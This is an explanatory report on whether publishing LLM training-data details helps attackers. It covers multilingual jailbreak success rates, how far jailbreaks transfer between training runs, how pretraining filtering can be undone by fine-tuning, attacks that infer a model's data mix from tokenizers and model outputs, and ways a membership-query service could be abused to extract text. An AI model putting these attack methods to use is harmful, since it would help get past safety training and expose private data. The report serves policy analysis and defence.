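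Results for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, are less clear. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested agents in seven languages and found that they were not consistently easiest to misuse in Urdu and Telugu, the two languages with the least text. One model was harder to misuse in Telugu than in English.

So the gap has nearly closed in some leading models, at least for widely spoken languages, but an attacker could still find it elsewhere.

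### Whether the data predicts the weak spots

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to 200 plainly worded harmful requests in five of those languages.

| Model | English | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
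| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 26.5% | 44.5% | 17.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 33.0% | 49.5% |

Models were generally less safe in languages they were less proficient in (correlation −0.70), but an attacker could not reliably use this pattern to find a model's least safe language. The two Qwen models belong to the same family and were probably trained on similar data, yet one was least safe in Telugu and the other in Swahili. Llama 3.1 8B was about as unsafe in Turkish as in Swahili, even though Turkish has far more text online. The order also changed with the type of request. English was the safest language overall for plain requests but the least safe for one kind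 of jailbreak.

A model may also know a language too poorly for its answers in that language to be useful to an attacker. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found fewer harmful answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu than in English, but more gibberish. The rate of harmful answers in Afrikaans was close to the English rate, although Afrikaans has about as tiny a share of Common Crawl as Kiswahili. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) similarly warns that apparent safety in low-resource languages may partly reflect poor writing ability. An attacker would want a language that the model knows well but that safety training missed, and a language's share of the pretraining data isn't enough to identify one.

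In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how much a model's data reveals about its weaknesses. They started with small models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 mixtures of data, with three runs per mixture. The three runs differed only in random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its data. Chang and colleagues then put each model through the same safety training in two separate runs, producing 150 models, and tested them all on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

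They then measured how closely pairs of models agreed on which prompts worked, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| What the two models shared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Sharing training data made two models only slightly more alike in which jailbreaks worked best on them. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates against one model was also the most effective against a model from another run on the same data only 27% of the time. The data mattered much more to how often a model failed overall, accounting for about 49% of the variation, though with a wide margin of error.

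A detailed account of the data might therefore help an attacker choose a weak model, but it would reveal little about which prompts would jailbreak that model. The experiment tested only models with at most 1 billion parameters. It also did not compare languages, so a language that is almost absent from safety training could still be a better clue to which prompts would work than an ordinary difference in data.

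### What a lookup would save an attacker

No published experiment appears to have compared attackers who had a model's data documentation with attackers who did not. Zingg and colleagues make a plausible argument, but the studies they cite on languages with weak safety training don't measure how much the documentation helps someone find those languages.

The saving is probably small. Lee and colleagues collected 81,900 answers from 13 models in ten languages, or 6,300 per model. At a cent per answer, testing one model would cost $63. An attacker could also read published results like those in the table above, which measure the failures directly and so are a better guide than the training data.

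Documentation could help attackers more against a closed service, where the company might suspend an account that sends hundreds of harmful requests. But models with open data generally have open weights too, so anyone who can read the full training data can usually download the model, test it privately without limit, and cheaply remove its refusals with further training. Full data is therefore available mainly for models that attackers have the least need to study this way. A closed developer that published only the share of its training data in each language would be an exception.

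### Four disclosures about safety training

| What the developer discloses | What an attacker could learn | What others could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The language mix of pretraining | Which languages the model probably knows | Whether the model might suit their language |
| The language mix of safety data | Which languages the developer neglected | Where they need to test the model |
| The list of refused topics | Very little | What the model should refuse, and what the list omits |
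| The safety examples themselves | Which cases and wordings the training covered | Whether the examples are sound, and whether they overlap with safety tests |

The language mix of pretraining data is the least worrying of these, since anyone can test whether a model can use Irish by writing to it in Irish. The European form already covers which languages are included, but not the amount of data in each. The language mix of safety data is more sensitive because it directly shows which languages were neglected. The risk is greatest when a developer publishes both, because an attacker needs to compare them.

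Developers already publish the broad topics their safeguards cover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 names biology and cybersecurity as areas where the model has extra safeguards. Attackers would guess these topics anyway, and can confirm them by seeing which requests the model refuses. Test results by topic reveal more. According to *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of test results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model failed more than 25% of the time on harmful requests about illegal drugs, compared with less than 5% for an earlier model. These figures could interest an attacker, but they also let outsiders check whether the next model does better.

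The examples themselves carry the most information and the most risk. Some pair a dangerous request with a better and a worse answer, and the worse answer may contain what the model is supposed to withhold. A developer could publish the requests without those answers.

Many safety examples are already public, however, including the Tülu 3 collection that Chang and colleagues used. Because the collection was open, they could see that it contained some of the jailbreak prompts they planned to use as tests, and they removed them. Outsiders would struggle to spot such an overlap if the safety data were secret. When they replaced the Tülu 3 safety examples with other public ones, different jailbreak prompts still worked on models from different pretraining runs, so an attacker who had read every example would still have needed to test each model.

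### Announcing that dangerous text was removed

A developer can also remove dangerous text before pretraining, so that a successful jailbreak exposes less. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models had much less knowledge of the subject and did no worse on general tests. They also resisted attempts to restore this knowledge through training on up to 300 million tokens of text.

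The filtered models could still use the removed information if someone supplied it, although a person who already has the documents can read them without a model. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. In earlier studies, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. A regulator should therefore find "we removed toxic content" less reassuring than "we removed technical material on weapons".

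Even the second statement may overstate what filtering achieves. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which filtering reduced a model's score on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, and the paper reports the change as a 33% reduction relative to that baseline. The researchers also tried adding a second check by the classifier that had done best on invented test documents, but on real data this made the model slightly better at the dangerous questions. A developer could truthfully report that it had used its best classifier, and a regulator would not know that the classifier had failed, so disclosing the test scores would be more informative.

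In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

Announcing in general terms that data was filtered gives attackers little help, because they could guess that a developer had removed text about biological weapons, or test the model and find that it gave no useful answers. A list of the removed documents is much more dangerous, because it would gather hazardous material in one place. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the removed documents. As with LAION's links, a developer that publishes its data both before and after filtering reveals what it removed, because attackers can compare the two versions.

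Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, show why removed data deserves more protection than the fact that it was removed. They trained protein language models on data without viral proteins, which made the models worse at predictions about viruses. Further training on the removed data restored this ability, using only about $80 of computing even for the largest model. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 to create a research dataset on hazardous subjects and its tests. Where suitable data is hard to find, the data would be an attacker's main expense, and a developer that published the data it had removed would spare them that expense.

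The protein study also supports disclosing that filtering took place. The developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had said that they excluded viral data. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, could therefore investigate whether this kind of safeguard lasts. A regulator who relied only on the developers' statements might have thought the protection much stronger than it was.

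### People who need to know about the gaps

Speakers of small languages bear much of the risk when safety training neglects their language. A firm building an advice service in Irish might assume that a model that refuses to give dangerous advice in English will also refuse in Irish. If the model's developer keeps the gap secret, the firm may discover it only when a customer receives a harmful answer.

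Outside testers could use the language mix of safety data to decide where to look. It is as imperfect a guide for them as for attackers, but it is more useful to them because an attacker needs only one weak language, while a tester who wants to protect every user has to consider thousands. Testers can also ask a developer to add safety examples in a language it has left out. Deng and colleagues found that further training on safety examples in several languages reduced the problem, and *LSR* provides a test that other developers can add to their own evaluations.

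Some gaps may take less new data to fix than Zingg and colleagues' explanation suggests. They think a model may know a language well enough to answer a request but not well enough to recognise it as harmful. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models' internal activity distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in 23 languages, even where the models often failed to refuse. In one model, strengthening an internal signal taken from well-resourced languages restored many of the refusals. Such repairs are easier before release, because a model is difficult to patch once people have downloaded it.

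The Irish firm would learn more from test results in Irish than from the number of Irish safety examples. Those results could also help an attacker, but an attacker can run the same tests for a few dollars. The firm may currently find no such results. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and found little difference among them. If developers also named the languages they support but have not tested for safety, the firm would know to run its own tests before offering advice.

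## Whether keeping the data secret protects anyone

A few details of training data, such as the name of a private source, could clearly help an attacker. A developer that publishes almost nothing needs a much broader argument. The security case for keeping a detail secret has four premises:

1. Attackers do not already know it.
2. They cannot find it out another way.
3. They could do more harm if they knew it.
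4. It would help attackers more than it would help defenders.

All four conditions have to be true of the same detail, so a developer can't justify hiding the mix of languages in its training data by pointing out that its filter settings are sensitive. These conditions don't cover trade secrets.

### What attackers can assume or look up

Closed laboratories don't publish full lists of their sources, but other developers have published enough for outsiders to guess what those sources are. Meta reported that 67% of the data for its first LLaMA model came from Common Crawl, 15% from C4 (a filtered part of Common Crawl) and 4.5% from Wikipedia (cited in *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024). An attacker who assumes that a large model learned from Common Crawl and Wikipedia will probably be right, so refusing to confirm it protects hardly anyone.

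Website owners can find out more, because web servers log their visitors and well-behaved crawlers include their names in their requests. The Harbour Gazette's editor could see whether a developer's own crawler had fetched the 2016 court report, though not whether the report survived filtering. Publishers and developers also announce some licensing deals, as OpenAI and the German publisher Axel Springer did in December 2023. Readers of such an announcement learn the source, but not necessarily how much of its text the developer used.

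### Working out the mix from a tokenizer

Many companies publish a model's tokenizer even when they keep the model closed, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate their bills. Developers build a tokenizer from a large sample of text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that appears most often, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore reveals which pairs were most common in the sample.

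Hayase and colleagues use this order to estimate the mix of data. They collect some text in each category, such as English or computer code, apply the tokenizer's merges to it and count the pairs at every step. The pair that the tokenizer merged must have been at least as common in the whole mix as any other pair. If αᵢ is category i's share of the data, cᵢ(m) is how often the merged pair appears in that category, and cᵢ(p) is the same for any other pair, then:

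Σ αᵢcᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢcᵢ(p)

Suppose the data contains only English and code, and the first merge joined "t" and "h". In equal samples, "th" appears 30 times in English and 5 times in code, while a semicolon followed by a new line appears 20 times in code and never in English. If α is the share of English, 30α + 5(1 − α) must be at least 20(1 − α), so English made up at least a third of the data. Thousands of further merges narrow the range. Because real samples never match the original data perfectly, the method finds the shares that violate these inequalities by the smallest total amount.

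The researchers tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With 112 languages, the typical error in a language's share was about 0.01 percentage points. With five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, it was about 1.3 points, because all five use much the same vocabulary. The method was also less accurate when the attacker's samples came from a different kind of source than the training data. With ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.02 points to 1.7 when the researchers used Wikipedia to analyse tokenizers trained on other web text.

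They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers and estimated that the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was 63% code and only 3% non-English text, while the data for GPT-4o's was 39% non-English. The firm planning an advice service in Irish might therefore learn more from a tokenizer than from the official European summary, which can leave out these shares.

However, a tokenizer may be trained on different data from the model. For LLaMA, the method estimated 23% books and 11% web pages, whereas Meta had reported 4.5% books and 82% from Common Crawl and C4. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so those merges can't be used to infer Meta's own data. A developer can also keep its tokenizer private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

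Tokenizers can also reveal individual collections of text. A string becomes a token only if it appears often enough in the training data, and a generally rare string may do so because one source keeps repeating it. OpenAI's tokenizers contain the token "davidjl", which comes from a Reddit user's data, according to Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*. Their best test of whether a collection had helped to train a tokenizer reached an AUC of 0.771, well above guessing but far from certain. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, improved on it by concentrating on rare tokens. Removing those tokens weakened their test but did not defeat it. The Gazette's editor could try such a test on the whole archive, but it would not help the defendant, who wants to know about one article.

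### Working out the mix from answers and weights

A model's writing also reflects its training data. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, estimated the mix of that data by giving models neutral prompts, sorting the answers into categories with a classifier, and correcting for the classifier's known mistakes. With six broad categories, the estimated mix overlapped with the true one by 79% to 95%. The overlap fell to 30% for a model trained on 87 programming languages.

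For Olmo 3, the estimated share of web pages was within two percentage points of the documented figure, but the estimate for Wikipedia was 8.3% when the true share was 0.04%. The method also could not tell C4 from the rest of Common Crawl. It can show that a model learned mostly from the web, but not from which sites. It also cannot detect a category that the researchers did not include. Post-training may distort the results too, making them less reliable for chatbots.

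Fine-tuned models can reveal narrower facts through property inference, in which an attacker estimates a proportion in the data. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. They had the models write new conversations and counted the female patients. For a Llama 3 model trained to write both sides, the estimates were off by about 1 percentage point. For one trained to write only the doctor's replies, they were off by 6 to 24 points, because a patient's gender appears mostly in the patient's own words.

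An attack on a model trained on a hospital's records might reveal how many of its patients have HIV, which the hospital might not want people to know. Domingo-Ferrer argues that such attacks pose little risk to privacy because they reveal a fact about the dataset and not about any one patient. He makes an exception for data about only one or a few people, such as the health readings on one person's phone. His argument is mostly right, and the hospital usually has more to lose from such an attack than its patients do.

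If the weights are public, an attacker can compare a model before and after fine-tuning. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used this comparison to estimate each category's share of the fine-tuning data, with an average error of 4.6 points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, two small, older models. Assuming equal shares would have given an error of 15.4. The method also needs samples from the source of the fine-tuning data, which an outsider may not have. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) estimates the pretraining mix from weights alone, but only for models with at most 150,000 parameters.

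Developers can mask some of these proportions. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, trained models further so that their answers reflected a proportion the developer had chosen instead of the real one. This would mislead auditors as well as attackers.

| Fact about an undocumented model | What outsiders can work out |
|---|---|
| It used Common Crawl or Wikipedia | They can usually assume so |
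| Its languages and their shares | A good estimate, if the tokenizer is public and learned from similar data |
| Its mix of web pages, books and code | A rough estimate, less reliable after post-training |
| Its licensed sources | Their names, if someone announced the deals |
| Its private fine-tuning sources | Perhaps some proportions, but not the names |
| Its exact filter thresholds | None of these methods reveals them |
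| Its safety training examples | Where the model fails, but not the examples themselves |

### Whether the hidden details would do harm

Even if the facts in the top half of the table were secret, learning them would help an attacker little. An exact list of proportions is unlikely to help much in attacking an ordinary pretrained model, since Hayes and colleagues' attack was unreliable even with data from the target's own pool.

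Secrecy provides some protection when it covers more sensitive details, such as the name of an addiction forum, the settings of a filter designed to catch poisoned text, or the language mix of the safety data. But there are few such details, and they don't include most of what the European and Californian rules ask for.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Computer security experts have long distrusted secrecy as a defence. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy stole the whole system. The mathematician Claude Shannon later wrote that "the enemy knows the system being used." Ciphers built on this principle depend only on a key, a short secret that users can replace.

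Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this tradition to AI. They accept that hiding a system's design can slow attackers down, but they object to relying on it because the flaws remain and the designers may feel safer than they are. Openness lets other people find those flaws and avoid repeating them. It doesn't require publishing everything immediately, since researchers commonly report a flaw privately and publish it once the developer has had time to fix it.

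Kerckhoffs's principle fits some parts of training data better than others. Cryptographers publish their ciphers but not the messages people send with them. A description of a filter is like a cipher, but a post from a patients' forum is more like a message, and Kerckhoffs gave no reason to publish messages.

Training data also has no equivalent of an encryption key, which its owner can change after a theft to protect later messages. If people learn that a chatbot was trained on an addiction forum, the developer cannot change that fact, and the model may keep what it memorised until the developer retrains it. Filter settings come closest, because a developer can change them before the next crawl, but doing so does not remove anything from an existing model.

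Kerckhoffs's principle is more useful to developers as a test than as a rule about publication. The test is whether a developer's poison filter would still work if attackers knew its settings. If it wouldn't, keeping the settings secret may delay attackers, but the filter needs improvement.

### Four differences between models and software

Supporters of open AI often compare it to open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect. Zingg and colleagues argue that the comparison fails in four ways:

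| Difference | Open-source software | Open language models |
|---|---|---|
| Limited reproducibility | Anyone can rebuild the program from its code and compare the two versions bit by bit | Retraining is very expensive, and the same data and code will probably produce different weights |
| Difficulty of patching | Most fixes change a few lines, and users can get them through automatic updates | Quick fixes are unreliable and sometimes only hide the problem, so the developer may have to retrain |
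| Harm to third parties | Users who install a fix protect themselves | An attacker can keep the old version and use it to harm people who have never used the model |
| Low interpretability | People can read the code and work out what it does | The data is too large to inspect closely, and nobody can reliably predict the model's behaviour from it |

The problems with patching and third parties are strong reasons to be careful about releasing weights, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. They are much weaker reasons to withhold documentation, since a developer that publishes its sources but keeps its weights private can still filter dangerous answers, suspend accounts and withdraw the model. Zingg and colleagues studied models with open weights, data and code together, and identified open weights as the greatest help to attackers.

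Open data helps defenders less because training is hard to reproduce. A dishonest developer could publish a clean dataset and train on a different one, and outsiders could not prove this by retraining. Attested training, in which secure hardware records the training run, might eventually solve the problem. Even without it, outsiders can dispute a developer's claim to have used the published dataset, for example by extracting a long passage from the model that the dataset doesn't contain. Thiel also found abuse images in LAION-5B without having to show which models had been trained on them.

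Low interpretability is a serious obstacle for defenders who don't know what they are looking for, which is why searching open data for poison often fails. It matters far less to a novelist looking for their own book or a researcher looking for test questions. It may also hinder attackers, who can't be sure what their planted text will do to a model.

Whether the fourth premise is true therefore depends on which detail is disclosed. Language shares help the Irish firm and are of little use to an attacker, so the premise is probably false for them. It is probably true for private records, the names of sensitive private sources and the exact settings of a poison filter. Even for those, the argument is only a reason not to publish them, because a developer can share them with an auditor who keeps them confidential without giving them to attackers.

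### Legal risk for open developers

Secrecy protects developers from lawsuits more reliably than it protects the public from attacks. Zingg and colleagues point out that open data provides "indisputable proof" that a developer used someone's work. To prove the same thing about a closed model, the Gazette's editor would have to extract the court report from the model or obtain the developer's records. If two developers used the same article, the one that disclosed it would be easier to sue.

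The law on training with copyrighted work is unsettled, and developers have no sure way to remove the legal risk. They can screen out personal details and train a model to repeat less text word for word, but both methods are imperfect, and nobody knows whether courts will consider them sufficient. A lawsuit could affect a model's users, who might lose access to it or face claims themselves. Governments may be especially wary, because their use of a model draws attention to its data.

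These risks have contributed to a decline in open training data. Some developers now publish most, but not all, of their data. NVIDIA, for example, withheld the part of its Nemotron 3 training data that it had no right to redistribute. Others publish links, but the linked material can disappear, as the books in the public RedPajama dataset did. Open developers may also avoid good private data because its owners would not allow publication, and this can make their models worse than closed ones.

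A duty to answer rights holders' questions would reduce this disadvantage if it applied to closed developers too, because the Gazette's editor could then ask both kinds of developer the same question. But it would also expose closed developers to more lawsuits, so they would have a strong reason to oppose it.

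## Giving different audiences different amounts of detail

A developer can show an auditor a private source or a filter setting without publishing it. Statistical agencies have shared confidential records in a similar way for decades. *Releasing Microdata* (Shlomo, 2010) describes three ways for researchers to get survey records: public files, more detailed files under contract, and on-site laboratories where registered researchers use the unaltered data. A panel of experts generally decides what the agency releases.

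The panel needs an estimate of the risk. One method starts with every person whose combination of details, such as age, job and place of residence, occurs only once in the file. If F people in the whole population share that combination, someone who matches the record to one of them at random has a 1/F chance of being right. Adding up 1/F for all these people gives the expected number of correct matches. If there are 1,000 of them and F is 50 for each, that number is 20. A panel might accept that risk for a file shared with researchers under contract but not for a public file. Agencies rarely know F, so they estimate it with a statistical model.

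### The Five Safes

Many agencies plan access with the Five Safes, a framework that began as a 2003 proposal at the UK's Office for National Statistics. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, show how its five questions apply to three versions of the same dataset:

| Question | Public file | Licensed download | Secure research centre |
|---|---|---|---|
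| Projects: is this a proper use of the data? | No check | Online application | Application that a person reviews |
| People: can the users handle it responsibly? | No check | Licence | Compulsory training |
| Settings: does the workplace protect it? | No control | Online guidance | Isolated computers |
| Outputs: could the results expose anyone? | No check | No check | Staff review every result |
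| Data: is the level of detail right? | Fully anonymised | Little geographical detail | Only names and similar identifiers removed |

A release does not have to be "safe" in every row, because strong controls in one can make up for weak ones in another. There are no controls on who uses a public file or how, so all the protection has to be in the data. Licensed files still need some protection in the data because, as the Five Safes website points out, researchers can be careless or forgetful. In a secure research centre, researchers can analyse very detailed records but cannot take them away.

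### An audit of one training corpus

Suppose a developer says it filtered out web pages that expose private individuals. A university team wants to know how many news reports naming people accused of minor offences are still in the training data. The Harbour Gazette's court report could be one of them.

**Projects.** An independent panel approves the study because nobody could answer the question from the developer's public summary. The team also asked to search for pirated novels, but the panel requires a separate application for that, along with a plan for deleting the team's working files from the approved study.

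**People.** Three researchers train in handling confidential data and sign an agreement. The panel turns down a fourth, who advises a rival developer.

**Settings.** The team works at the developer's office, on a computer with no internet connection that logs every search.

The names have to stay in the data because the team is counting them. The developer leaves out private messages and safety examples because the team doesn't need them. Green and Ritchie cite a suggestion that planners decide the level of detail last, once they know who will use the data, where and for what.

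The team wants to take away three outputs: a table of counts by language and year, ten example sentences, and a note on why the filter failed. The table shows only two reports in Irish from 2016, so the checker has the team combine several years and makes sure nobody can recover the original number by subtraction. The team replaces the example sentences with invented ones. According to the note, the filter skips any page that begins with a date. Knowing this would help someone get harmful text past the filter, so only the developer and the regulator receive the full note. The public learns that the filter missed 12% of the reports because of a formatting error.

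Unlike a statistical agency's checker, this one also has to look for facts that would help poisoners.

A census agency guards answers that other people gave and usually has little reason to hide what researchers find in them, but the developer in this audit holds the data and is also under investigation. If the developer employed the checker, it could call the 12% confidential, so the checker should work for the panel.

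### What European authorities and customers can see

The EU's AI Act also requires most developers to keep documentation that is more detailed than the public summary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply, includes a Model Documentation Form. The form has separate columns for the AI Office, for national authorities and for "downstream" firms that build products on the model. These are its entries about data:

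| Information about the data | Downstream firms | National authorities | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types, such as text or images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds of source, as tick boxes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer cleaned and processed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Subjects, regions and languages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for illegal content and unlawful use of personal data | No | Yes | Yes |
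| Checks for bias | No | Yes | Yes |
| Size | No | To one significant figure | To two significant figures |

For a model trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, the AI Office could see a total of 5.9 trillion and a national authority could see 6 trillion. The public would see only a range of 1 billion to 10 trillion.

The authorities receive these details only if the AI Office asks for them. The Office must state its legal basis and purpose, and request only what is strictly necessary. It must then keep the answers confidential and protect them from hackers. Developers keep old versions of the form for ten years after a model's release, so an investigator can ask about a model long after the staff who built it have left.

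Downstream firms get their column without asking, but it leaves out languages. A firm that wants to build an advice service in Irish would have to look in the public summary, which doesn't give amounts, or ask the developer. Under the code, a developer normally has 14 days to provide extra information that a firm needs to understand the model's abilities and limits, although it can still protect trade secrets. Leaving languages out of the column is a poor choice, because knowing a language's share of the pretraining data would do little to help an attacker.

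Even the AI Office's column consists of descriptions, with recommended lengths of 200 to 400 words. It doesn't require exact filter settings, the share of data from each source or any of the training text. The AI Office can request more, and would need to do so to find out what a filter had missed.

### Vetted researchers and lawyers

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model for research access. Since October 2025, researchers studying risks to society have been able to apply for internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator checks that applicants belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. A company that thinks a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security can ask the regulator to change it, but has to propose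 another way to provide suitable data. Legislators did not write these rules for training data, but a similar law could cover the university team's audit.

Courts have already made developers open their training data to opponents in lawsuits. In 2024, representatives of writers suing OpenAI, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, won permission to inspect its training data, which no outsider had seen before, according to Futurism. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge adopted conditions the two sides had agreed on. The inspectors had to work in a secure room, on a computer cut off from the internet and other networks. TechStory adds that they had to sign non-disclosure agreements and could not bring phones, cameras or their own computers. They could type notes on a computer OpenAI provided, but could not copy training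 data into them. At the end of each day, OpenAI's representatives supervised the transfer of the notes to another device.

These conditions resemble those of a secure research centre, except that the company under investigation monitors what leaves the room. A court later ordered OpenAI to produce a dataset called English Colang. The court kept the dataset's size and technical details sealed and had the parties update their plan for protecting it from hackers, according to the law firm Debevoise's commentary *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

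Access to the data doesn't guarantee a good search. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector without technical training might look only for exact wording. A developer could get around a disclosure rule that defined "use" as an exact match.

### Answers about a single site or book

Few people can afford a lawsuit to find out whether a developer used their work. For websites missing from a developer's public list, the European Commission recommends that developers voluntarily tell rights holders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped and trained on protected material from a particular domain. The Gazette's editor would get a yes or no for the newspaper's whole website. The answer wouldn't cover the 2016 court report specifically, or copies of it on other sites.

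Open developers can offer much more. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI launched in 2025, highlights long passages in an answer from one of the institute's models that also appear word for word in the training data. Users can open the matching documents. If an Olmo model answered a question about the court case in the Gazette's words, the editor could see which page contained them, though not whether the model had learned them from that page. The tool adds little risk, because anyone can download and search the same data.

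The largest public lookup for a closed developer came out of a lawsuit over pirated books. Anthropic had downloaded about 7 million files from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, and gave them to the authors' lawyers, who used them to compile a "Works List". Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup* explains how anyone can search the list by title, author, publisher or ISBN. Only claimants have to prove that they own the rights. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) put the number of works at 482,460, with a settlement of about $3,000 per work before fees and costs. By April 2026, rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the works.

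A novelist who finds their book on the list learns that Anthropic downloaded a pirated copy, but not whether it trained Claude on the book. The *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) states that Anthropic made further copies of only some of the pirated books for training. Anthropic says that no part of either library was in the training data of any language model it has released commercially.

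A book's absence from the list proves even less. The list has about one work for every 15 files, partly because the lawyers removed duplicates. They also left out books without an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and books whose owners had not registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) adds that *The Atlantic*'s LibGen search tool uses a March 2025 copy of the library, whereas Anthropic downloaded its files no later than August 2022. A book can therefore appear in the search tool but not in Anthropic's files, or the reverse.

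Still, the process shows how different levels of access can work together. The lawyers examined the files in private, and the public received a simple lookup that revealed none of the text.

### How a query service becomes an attack

The Works List covers published books, so a "yes" exposes nobody's private life. A service that answered questions about any text would be far more dangerous. Membership inference is often wrong about pretrained models, but an accurate query service would identify every document in the data and never flag one that wasn't there. The head of the school who suspected a teacher of posting on an addiction forum could submit the teacher's paragraph and get the answer with one query.

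An attacker could also use the service to recover text. Suppose the data contains a customer record, and the attacker knows all of it except the six-digit account number at the end. If the service accepts fragments, the attacker can submit the known words followed by 0, then by 1, and so on until the answer is "yes", and then move to the next digit. This takes at most 60 questions, compared with up to a million if the service accepts only complete records.

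Poisoners would benefit too. They could plant harmless pages in several styles, ask which ones the developer had kept, and use the most successful style for a real attack on the next model.

Developers could limit these risks in several ways:

| Remedy | What it prevents | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of ownership | Strangers asking about other people's work | Poisoners own the pages they plant |
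| Rate limits | Attacks that need many guesses | One answer may be enough to do harm |
| Minimum text length | Guesses built up from a few words | The attacker may already know a long passage |
| Noisy answers | Certainty about one document | Honest users get the same doubtful answer |
| Answers about whole domains only | Questions about one page | Some sites have a single page or author |

Proof of ownership works for the novelist but not for the defendant, who doesn't own the court report that names them. It also might not stop the head of the school, since the school might own a paragraph that the teacher wrote for its newsletter. A person looking for their own details could prove their identity instead, but the developer would need to avoid showing them records about someone else with the same name.

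With a limit of 100 questions a day, an attacker would need 27 years to make the million guesses, but one who could submit fragments would finish in a day. A minimum of 50 words wouldn't prevent this if the attacker knew the 50 words before the number. The service would have to match complete documents, and would then miss copies with small changes. Shen and colleagues point out that the length and uniqueness of a text affect whether such a query is feasible, since a common phrase may appear in thousands of unrelated documents.

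Noisy answers are much more useful to owners of large archives than to individuals. Suppose the service gives the true answer 75% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. A novelist who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer used their book would be only 75% sure after a "yes". The Gazette's editor could ask about all 40,000 articles and estimate the share the developer had used to within about one percentage point, because the errors would largely cancel out. The service must give the same answer each time someone submits the same document, or users could ask repeatedly and take the majority answer.

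Answering only about whole domains protects individual pages on a large site like the Gazette's. It protects much less on a blog with one author, and for a private forum the domain name itself may be sensitive. A public service should therefore leave out private sources. For published books and articles, a developer could reasonably require proof of ownership and the complete work, and limit the number of queries per day. The novelist and the editor could then get answers without the service giving strangers a way to search for people.

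### Objections to tiers

Developers may use restricted tiers as a reason to publish little. A company could tell the public that the AI Office has access to its data documentation, even if the AI Office has never asked for it. Shen and colleagues cite a warning about "transparency-washing", in which disclosure creates only the illusion of change. Green and Ritchie mention a UK government organisation that calls itself "Five Safes compliant", a label they consider meaningless because the framework sets no standard to comply with. They blame such box-ticking on poor implementation rather than the framework, but a framework that sets no standard makes box-ticking easy. Lawmakers could first set a minimum that developers must publish, then require them to state which details they have withheld, who may see those details, and whether anyone has seen them.

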